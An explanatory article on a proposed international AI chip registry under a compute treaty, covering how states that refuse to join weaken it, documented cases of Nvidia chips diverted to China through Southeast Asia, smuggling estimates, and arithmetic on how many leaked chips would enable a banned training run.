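# States outside an AI chip registry: how a compute treaty handles countries that refuse to join

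## What is a universal AI chip registry, and which states could stay outside it?

An AI chip registry is a proposed international record of the processors that companies and governments use to train and run large AI models. Each entry would list a chip's identity, owner and location, and someone would have to update it whenever the chip changed owner or moved. The registry is universal if every state takes part. People who want governments to limit or supervise AI development often return to the idea, because a government cannot check what a chip is doing without knowing where it is. As of December 2026, no such registry exists, and no treaty in force provides for one.

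A treaty of this kind would bind only its members (the draft texts call them "Parties"). A state that has not joined, or has joined and left, is a holdout and has no obligations to the registry.

### AI chips and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Analysts commonly express the capacity of other chips, or of a whole data center, in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. They measure a training run, the process that sets a model's internal numbers, by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

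A single AI chip is far too slow to train a modern model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the building of superintelligence. According to the draft, sixteen H100 chips running at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, one H100 would need about 96 years to train it, and a thousand would need about five weeks.

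A frontier developer needs thousands of chips working together, because chips that share a training job constantly exchange intermediate results. In practice this has meant very large buildings that use a lot of power, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detection is less certain for smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect progress in distributed training, where separate sites work on one model, to let many data centres act as one. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, with the search for secret buildings as a supplement.

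### From factory to destruction

The MIRI draft, a treaty to stop superintelligence, shows what tracking a chip would involve. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. They would need a registry of where the chips are to trust each other to follow either rule. A much milder treaty could also use a registry, and the bookkeeping would be similar.

Monitors follow AI chips from fabrication of the logic chip and its high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. A factory that monitors cannot cover must stop making AI chips until they can. For existing chips, each member has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the system. A cluster is a set of chips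 that share a site, have fast links between them (more than 25 gigabits per second between servers), or work on the same job over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the links between them, and their serial numbers "where available". Members send an updated version at least every 90 days. Private owners keep their property, though a small firm might have to move its machines to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

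A register updated every 90 days would be slow to track chips that fit in a suitcase, so the draft relies mostly on controlling transfers. A member must give at least 14 days' notice before any AI chip moves, at home or abroad. The chip cannot move until the agency approves, and inspectors may observe the move. When a chip crosses a border, the sending and receiving governments agree with the agency on the route, custody and receipt. The agency would normally approve transfers between members. If all this worked, the running ledger would record each transfer before it happened, and the quarterly register would serve as a check on the ledger.

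Members must keep broken and surplus chips in the registry and treat them as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction. Nobody may salvage parts without permission. Without these rules, an owner could report a rack of chips as scrap and then sell it.

### The chips below the line

The registration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues call smaller holdings "loose" chips. Members promise to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and detect new clusters, but they do not register loose chips. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues mention full registration as a stricter option but do not adopt it, because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once members have listed the clusters.

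That expectation may be right for the H100s of 2025, but it rests on a guess about ownership, and nobody has published a census. The draft also leaves unclear how a new chip could lawfully reach a small owner. Its production article has monitors follow every new chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster, and its transfer article covers all AI chips, yet small owners may keep chips outside the system.

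The 16-chip threshold limits how quickly someone could reach the banned training size with unregistered chips. Sixteen chips would need two years, but a hundred groups of 15, secretly pooled, would need about eight days if they could work together efficiently. The draft forbids such pooling, so enforcement depends on detecting it. A lower threshold would also be difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They concede that even the 16-chip threshold will be hard to enforce.

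Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, a threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into such algorithms as well, but this is among the most contested parts of the proposal, and a state that refused to join would be free to ignore it.

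### Where the idea came from

A universal AI chip registry would be modeled on nuclear accounting. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors check these declarations with measurements, cameras and seals. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketched how inspectors might verify a state's account of its AI chips by catching chips on their way to undeclared places, finding chips already there, and detecting tampering with chips at known sites. He was cautiously optimistic that a similar system could work for AI. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, but an earlier system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting.

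A chip registry would have the same weakness, since it consists of declarations. Baker also advised starting with a limited system that governments could extend quickly if they became more worried. The remit of nuclear inspectors had similarly grown from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a state. In a footnote, he wrote that states outside an agreement would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or blocked in some other way.

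Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, has proposed giving each chip a unique ID and entering it in a registry. If a ledger lists only the number of chips in a building, such as 4,000 H100s, an inspector cannot use it to check whether they are the same chips as last year.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart included a chip registry among 37 building blocks for verifying AI agreements. In their version, data centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. They rate the registry as highly feasible within a year. Their alternative, in which a secure processor on or beside each chip proves its location remotely, would take at least two years in its more robust form. The registry's rating covers only technical feasibility, since their report assumes strong political will from the outset. They also acknowledge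 that the first inventory could be quite difficult, because millions of chips already exist and, as far as they knew, nobody was tracking them centrally.

### Registering chips and forbidding sales

Governments already control AI chips without a registry, through export controls, which are rules by which a supplier state forbids some sales or allows them only under licence. The main agency using them is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Until November 2026 it required licences for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries, and for companies with headquarters in China and other restricted states wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule, in effect since 19 November, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)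 notes that buyers with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

A registry requires every owner to report their chips but mostly lets trade go ahead, so it only reaches owners whose government has agreed to it. Export control requires the seller to refuse a sale or apply for a licence, so it works without the consent of the buyer's government, at least until the chips leave the seller's hands. After that, the supplier depends on paperwork, tip-offs and prosecutions. A registry would work better at this later stage.

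The November rule and MIRI's draft also set very different thresholds. Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere needs a licence for covered chips if it will give companies from the restricted states more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip capacity. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, some 47 times the cluster size that MIRI's draft would register. The comparison is rough, because the November rule covers only capacity offered to particular customers, while the draft's threshold applies to capacity regardless of who uses it.

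Export controls have also begun to include some features of a registry. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects sellers to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. It also explains that if a data centre later starts serving a restricted customer, it must seek authorisation for chips it already has. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports Malaysia's trade minister as saying that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia does this, it will have part of a national registry. But different parties hold these records, and none of them would show a treaty body where the world's chips are.

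Diplomacy has produced nothing closer to a universal chip registry. In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes no shared register of chips. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

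### Who could stay outside

Holdouts differ in what they could leak, and the useful way to sort them is by that.

A buyer imports chips and uses them at home, so the registry loses track of the chips themselves at the border. A buyer also has the chips it bought before the treaty, and no 120-day deadline applies to it. Members could refuse to sell it more, as the MIRI draft would normally have them do, but they could not make it count the chips it already has.

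Transit states may have hardly any data centres, but they have ports, customs zones and trading firms that handle chips bound for users elsewhere. Smugglers already use such routes. BIS said it added the five countries in November because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of legally sold chips to buyers or places the sale did not permit. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration against smuggling in the same week that the United States added it to its licence list. A government can be a willing partner and still fail to stop smuggling through its ports, so joining a registry would not by itself stop a state from being a transit route.

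Host states rent out computing power, so a customer abroad can log in, train a model and take away the result without any chip moving. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. For a registry, the data centre's location is what matters. If it is in a member state, the registry lists its chips and inspectors can see how they are used, even when the customer comes from a holdout. Scher and colleagues accept such rentals and mention a ban as a possible further step. If the data centre is in a holdout, inspectors can see neither the machines nor the customers, some of whom might be companies from member states.

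A state that makes AI chips, or the machines that make them, could stay outside the registry and fill data centres with unregistered chips. Because the supply chain has so few firms, this is the rarest kind of holdout and probably the worst. Taiwan, which fabricates most of the world's AI chips, is a special legal case because its disputed status complicates joining any treaty led by China. It is also outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspection of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, which would make Taiwan part of the registry in practice without its formally joining.

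A state could also join and later leave. It would be the only kind of holdout whose clusters had been listed in the registry, and the list would be at most 90 days old if the state reported honestly. It may also have built up its chip stock with the treaty's approval. Scher and colleagues worry most about a state that joins, acquires a chip industry and withdraws, because chips wear out within a few years but factories keep producing them. Their draft treaty therefore requires the consent of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, for any sale of chipmaking equipment, while it routinely approves chip sales between members.

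A member that hides chips is breaking the treaty, which is a different problem from a state refusing to join. Under the draft treaty, a member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Executive Council called for a challenge inspection, while a holdout would have no such obligation.

Real states fall under several of these headings at once. China buys American chips under licence, makes its own, and has companies that rent computing power abroad, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. The MIRI draft assumes that China and the United States would both join, since they would run the treaty together. Current politics gives little reason to expect either to do so. At the UN Security Council in September, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control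 of AI. Twenty countries and the European Union then called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, as an opinion column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, pointed out.

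## How do legally sold AI chips reach forbidden buyers today?

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful to the seller. Until 19 November 2026, a Malaysian firm could buy advanced Nvidia servers without an American licence. A Chinese firm needed a licence, which it would not get for the best chips. A smuggler therefore had to find a company in a country like Malaysia to buy the servers, or set one up. No chip registry has been tested against diversion, so the evidence comes from export controls, and nearly all of it concerns chips that went to China.

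### The chain of sale

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre processors through other companies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe three sales channels. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, often small, and spread around the world.

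Each company in the supply chain can trace a chip roughly one sale ahead. Nvidia knows which builder or distributor received it. The builder knows its first buyer and keeps the machine's serial number for the warranty. A distributor knows the reseller, and the reseller knows the name on the purchase order. Only the final owner can be sure which building the machine is in.

Governments often know less than the companies do. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show total past shipments, not what a site holds today. General American record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs either. The country where the chips end up may have no list at all. In late November, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*.

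Investigators can learn very little from an invoice about where AI servers are. Nvidia linked 22 per cent of one quarter's billings to Singapore, yet a Singaporean minister told parliament that products delivered there accounted for less than 1 per cent of the company's revenue, as Malay Mail's *As share price dives, electronics services provider NationGate denies involvement* (2025) recounts. That gap can be innocent, since large companies often buy through one regional office and take delivery elsewhere. In March 2025 Singapore's home minister said that servers Dell and Super Micro had supplied to Singapore-based companies had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips.

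### Who is liable after a resale

American export law still applies to a controlled chip after it changes hands abroad. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who sends a restricted server to Shanghai without a licence breaks American law, even if no American takes part in the deal.

Nvidia and the server builders, at the top of the chain, face much less legal risk because they are not responsible for what a distributor or reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. To keep sellers from using ignorance as an excuse, BIS guidance says they must ask questions when they see a warning sign in a transaction and may not deliberately avoid information. Still, a seller who saw no warning sign has no general duty to go back a year later and check.

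Nvidia has long said that companies reselling systems built with its chips are responsible for their own compliance, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia*. It changed this position somewhat on 30 November, when it said it would start requiring overseas buyers to run software that tracks the chips' location.

The foreign reseller is the party most clearly liable and the hardest for American authorities to reach. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but a criminal case needs an indictment and usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing a chip through a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation from that company's government, because investigators would need to see the company's records and perhaps visit its premises. They rate document tracing as a weak check for the same reason, and because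 people forge documents.

### The Gigabyte rack

The clearest recent example involves Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The US does not authorise Blackwell chips for export to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the racks were too big to smuggle.

A company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, against GB300 hardware in a Shanghai data centre. In November 2026 its bank sent Chinese regulators a filing that listed one rack's serial number. unwire.hk's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found the filing and used a public warranty database to match the number to a rack that Gigabyte had built in Taiwan. Gigabyte at first declined to say who bought the rack or when.

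On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg published, Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that the company did not name the customer and did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. Gigabyte called it a sample unit and said it had obtained every required export permit and a signed agreement from the customer not to divert the rack. The customer was not one of the seven Southeast Asian firms that Washington had put on a trade blacklist the week before, according to *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*, from the minor outlet Newsbricks. Gigabyte also believed it had sent the same customer a few more small shipments since.

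Once somebody had the serial number of the rack in Shanghai, it took days to find the first buyer. Nobody could have traced the rack to Shanghai from Gigabyte's sales records. It came to light because its holder wanted a loan and the lender had to describe the collateral. If the holder had paid cash, Gigabyte's records would probably still point to Malaysia and nobody would be investigating. What happened in between is still unknown, including who moved the rack and who, if anyone, bought it from the Malaysian customer. An entry in a chip registry would have gone out of date in the same way if the customer's country had no duty to report the next move.

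The New York Times then used the method on a larger scale. Its reporters compared serial numbers in hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank with records on the Super Micro and Gigabyte websites. They found nearly 400 Nvidia servers at three Chinese companies with ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Blackwells. Of these chips, only the H200 can legally be exported to China, and many of the filings predate the December 2025 decision that allowed it.

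Super Micro replied that it did not do business with those companies, which may well be true because such servers often pass through middlemen. The count covers only machines pledged as loan collateral and listed by serial number, so it doesn't show how many others there are.

### Prosecutions and seizures

Prosecutors and customs officers have pieced together several other routes, mostly from emails, bank records and shipping papers.

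On 1 October 2026, U.S. federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. He was indicted on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The three counts, which remain allegations, are conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

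According to prosecutors, Lui emailed an associate in January 2024 that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers, and included a form on which the company acknowledged that American rules barred it from passing them on to restricted destinations (STL.News, *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme*, 2026). Earthmade then ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). Between January and October 2024, two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million.

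The compliance form is much like the assurance that Gigabyte obtained from its own customer. Such a form protects an honest seller, who can show that it asked. If the prosecutors are right, the form also gave a dishonest seller paperwork to keep on file.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald note that when inspectors came, the defendants allegedly showed them dummy machines in place of servers that had already left for China. Super Micro says it has been cooperating with the investigation. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, had told the science committee of the US House of Representatives about a similar trick, which The Information reported in December 2024. Physical inspections are supposed to catch what paperwork misses, but these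 accounts suggest that a determined smuggler can prepare for them.

In an older case, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) observe in *5G CATS*, a proposal for locating chips by radio, that investigators in this case and Earthmade's worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the shipments.

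Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it prosecutes fraud instead. Its police say that firms falsely told suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, that the servers they were buying were for their own use in Singapore. In July 2026 the authorities charged four firms, including Aperia International, with making false claims when buying servers. In November they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the case involves five individuals and six companies, and that Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027. He faces up to ten years in prison on each charge.

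The Singapore charges do not depend on where the servers ended up, and the investigators have not established that any of the 917 reached China. Bloomberg did trace 22 Dell servers from a related firm, Aperia Cloud Services, to a Shanghai company that Alice Huang founded, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia International in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

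Malaysian customs officers have caught some shipments leaving the country. On 15 October 2026 they seized 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The papers described the machines as electrical components. The servers were being shipped from one Asian country to another, neither of which the customs department has named, without the permit that Malaysian law has required since 2025. Associated Press (2026) reports that officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted operations, including one in June when they seized 72 servers. The investigation is open.

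Those two seizures come to 102 servers, or about 800 chips if each server held the usual eight. The seizures are useful but amount to a small fraction of any of the estimates of the total.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

In the largest single claim, The Information reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed and connected firms in Singapore, Malaysia and China had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China since 2023, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

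Several reports are relevant to the claim but don't settle it. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023 and was soon one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that an American official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *تحقيقان يكشفان شبكة آسيوية لتمرير رقائق «إنفيديا» إلى الصين*, citing the Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal, reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of firms it would not sell to, and that Indonesian police who raided another of the company's sites in early 2026 found server racks with no processors.

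A data centre would probably have boxes and empty racks if its chips were being diverted, but it might also have them if it was behind schedule or had sent equipment away for repair.

Trade data reviewed by the Financial Times show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported about $4.6 billion of goods from a single supplier in the year to December 2025. Reuters has seen 110 internal contract approvals covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. Neither figure measures smuggling, and Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* states that the contract documents do not show whether the hardware reached China or whether Chinese companies used it over a network. Renting out computing power from Southeast Asia was legal at the time, and The Information's account includes that route as well as physical shipment.

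Malaysia's statements have been guarded. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related hardware had left the country. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that on 13 November the trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking whether imported chips had been re-exported. That denial bears on Megaspeed's claim in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and the ministry had found nothing illicit. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether the country served as a transit hub, but the home minister declined to say whether they had found supporting evidence. In late November, without waiting for a finding, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed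 and several related companies over the risk of diversion.

An honest inventory could answer much of this. Investigators know roughly what Speedmatrix imported, so they would need to count the chips still in the Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, by serial number, and explain the difference. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to do this count, but as of mid-November it had not disclosed how many chips it owned or which models. A registry with inspectors would have produced the count routinely if Malaysia and Indonesia had belonged to it.

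### How many chips, and at what price

Smuggling on this scale seems to be recent. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described smuggling as already happening "to a limited extent". Allen testified that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources told him large H100 operations were under way by early 2024. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

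There are two serious estimates of the total. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the estimate by feeding press reports, online listings and other open evidence into a probabilistic model. Where server sellers stated their stock, the average listing offered around 1,200 restricted processors, and the listings together implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

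The more recent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The bottom of the range reflects the nearly 300,000 documented in indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

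The two medians are not directly comparable. CNAS counted chips in one year, while Epoch AI counted computing capacity over the whole period to 2025, and a newer chip can count as more than one H100. Both estimates rest on much the same kind of evidence, so neither independently confirms the other. The Information's 240,000 chips should not be added to Epoch AI's total, which may already include some of the same shipments.

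Advertisements are the weakest part of this evidence, because a trader can advertise stock it does not have and two traders can advertise the same stock. In October 2026 a Chinese reseller called Runli offered Russian customers 80 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which it said were in Malaysia. WireScreen, the research firm that found the offers, could not confirm that any Runli shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips.

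Customs statistics give partial evidence of smuggling that does not depend on smugglers' claims. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons, such as goods stopping at a third port, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way alone.

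People take the risk because the chips sell for high prices. Reuters found in April 2026 that a server with eight B300 chips was selling for around $1 million on China's grey market, or about $125,000 a chip. Earthmade's H100 servers had cost about $282,000 each in 2024, or $35,000 a chip if they held eight. The B300 is a newer and much faster chip, so the difference is not the smuggler's margin. People familiar with the Southeast Asian trade told the Financial Times that diverted chips sold for more than their original value after journeys that could take weeks. The newspaper's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported in July 2025 that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and quoted a distributor who compared the trade to a seafood market and said "there's no shortage."

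These quantities are large by the standards of the treaty drafts. Even Epoch AI's low figure of 290,000 H100-equivalents would fill 290 data centres of 1,000 each, and Scher and colleagues were not sure intelligence agencies would find data centres that small.

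## What does a single holdout reopen?

Suppose a member state's register lists 20,000 H100s in one data centre, and somebody has secretly removed 1,000 of them. Inspectors could discover this without counting every chip, by picking serial numbers at random from the register and asking the operator to produce those chips. Baker gives a formula for how many they need to check: n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N), where p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of missing chips and N is the number on the register. In this case, checking 45 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

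Baker thinks inspectors could also plausibly use the register to trace a violation to a particular facility or vehicle, its owner and its host state, as long as owners had to guard their chips against theft. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any other member could then complain. The host state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the Executive Council found a breach, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

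Now suppose the treaty allows a supplier to sell the same 20,000 chips to a buyer in a holdout. The record ends with the sale. The buyer can resell 1,000 chips the next day, and neither the buyer nor its government has to tell anyone. Inspectors have no list to sample from and no right to enter. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspection can confirm that the right chips are present only if inspectors know which chips should be there. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could ask a holdout for information, but the holdout could ignore the request. Members also promise not to hide things from each other's satellites, but that promise doesn't bind a holdout.

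Members would still know that a holdout had received, say, 20,000 chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry of chipmakers' production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one in which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. Neither registry could show how many of the 20,000 were still there, because resellers inside the holdout would have no obligation to report.

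### A third way for a chip to go missing

Baker's case for chip accounting depends on the argument that if a chip turns up at an undeclared site, someone either made it secretly or moved it from a declared site. Inspectors who watch the factories and the declared sites therefore cover every possible origin. This works if every state is a member. But once members sell chips to a holdout, a hidden chip could also have been made in a declared factory, sold lawfully to a buyer in the holdout state, and then sent on by that buyer.

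Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. If tracking works, they argue, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the treaty starts, because no new chips escape afterwards. They also think that, of the three, searching fails first as clusters get smaller. Selling chips to a holdout would let new ones escape, so inspectors would have to keep searching.

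### Four cases

A very simple model helps to compare the possibilities:

hidden flow = chips sold to the holdout × share sent on

The supplier knows how many chips it sells to the holdout, but nobody outside the holdout knows what share is sent on. For example, if the supplier sells 20,000 H100s a year and 5 per cent are sent on, that adds 1,000 hidden chips a year.

| Case | Hidden chips in the example | Who must account for them |
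|---|---|---|
| Every state is a member | None through lawful sales | Last registered owner and its state |
| One holdout, supplied freely | 1,000 every year | Nobody |
| One holdout, denied supply | 1,000 once, from old stock | Nobody |
| One holdout, denied supply, but a careless member leaks to it | 1,000 a year until inspectors notice | The careless member |

Smuggling would still be possible if every country joined. Thieves could take chips, owners could bribe inspectors, and "loose" holdings would remain unregistered. Sixty-three loose lots of 16 chips come to just over 1,000. But anyone moving chips out of a registered cluster would have to break a rule in a place where inspectors can look.

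If members can supply the holdout freely, the seller breaks no rule and the reseller has no duty to anyone. Only a member state that receives the chips and hides them is in breach. If chips last four years, receiving 1,000 a year builds up a hidden stock of about 4,000.

Cutting off supply stops that accumulation but leaves the holdout with the chips it bought before the treaty. I have assumed above that it has 20,000 of these and passes on the same 5 per cent. It could pass on more, particularly if refusal drove up the black-market price, but it could not replace what it sold unless it made its own chips. In a post defending its draft against the objection that some countries will not join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects holdouts' stocks to shrink as chips break and become obsolete.

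Under the draft, the agency routinely approves chip sales between members, so a firm in a careless member country could import thousands of chips and let some of them be smuggled to the holdout. At first the loss would be as large as under free supply. But the chips would be missing from a registered site, a check of 45 serial numbers would probably reveal this, and the agency could then refuse to approve further transfers to that country. How long this took would depend on the inspectors. The Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled theirs with dummy machines, so it could take much longer than the 90 days between register updates. Even so, a treaty would probably lose fewer chips through a careless member than through a holdout that it supplied freely, since only the member's losses leave evidence that inspectors can use.

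### How large a leak matters

How dangerous 1,000 hidden chips are depends on what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues allow two years (730.7 days) for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 11,700 chip-days. At that rate, 1,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times larger and would take the same chips about 16 years.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that ban training above a fixed size. MIRI's is the strictest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets the limit at 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, both set it at 10²⁷. The table applies the same arithmetic to these limits and to the 5 × 10²⁶ run.

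| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time for 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year | Share of a 20,000-chip sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 32 | 0.16% |
| 10²⁵ | 117 days | 320 | 1.6% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 years | 16,000 | 80% |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | 32,000 | 160% |

Under MIRI's limit, a holdout that passed along one in every 600 chips from its shipment would supply enough to complete a banned run within a year. If the limit were 10²⁷, a banned run would take more than a year and a half even if the holdout passed along the entire shipment.

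These figures assume that computing speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, that the chips run at half their peak speed, and that one owner gets them all and runs them day and night. Real clusters do worse, especially if the chips arrive in small batches without a fast network between them. But the conclusions at the two ends of the table would hold even if these assumptions were far off. At a tenth of the assumed efficiency, 1,000 chips would still pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. The 16-year run would fail even at the assumed efficiency, because the chips would wear out long before it finished. Newer chips would shorten all the times.

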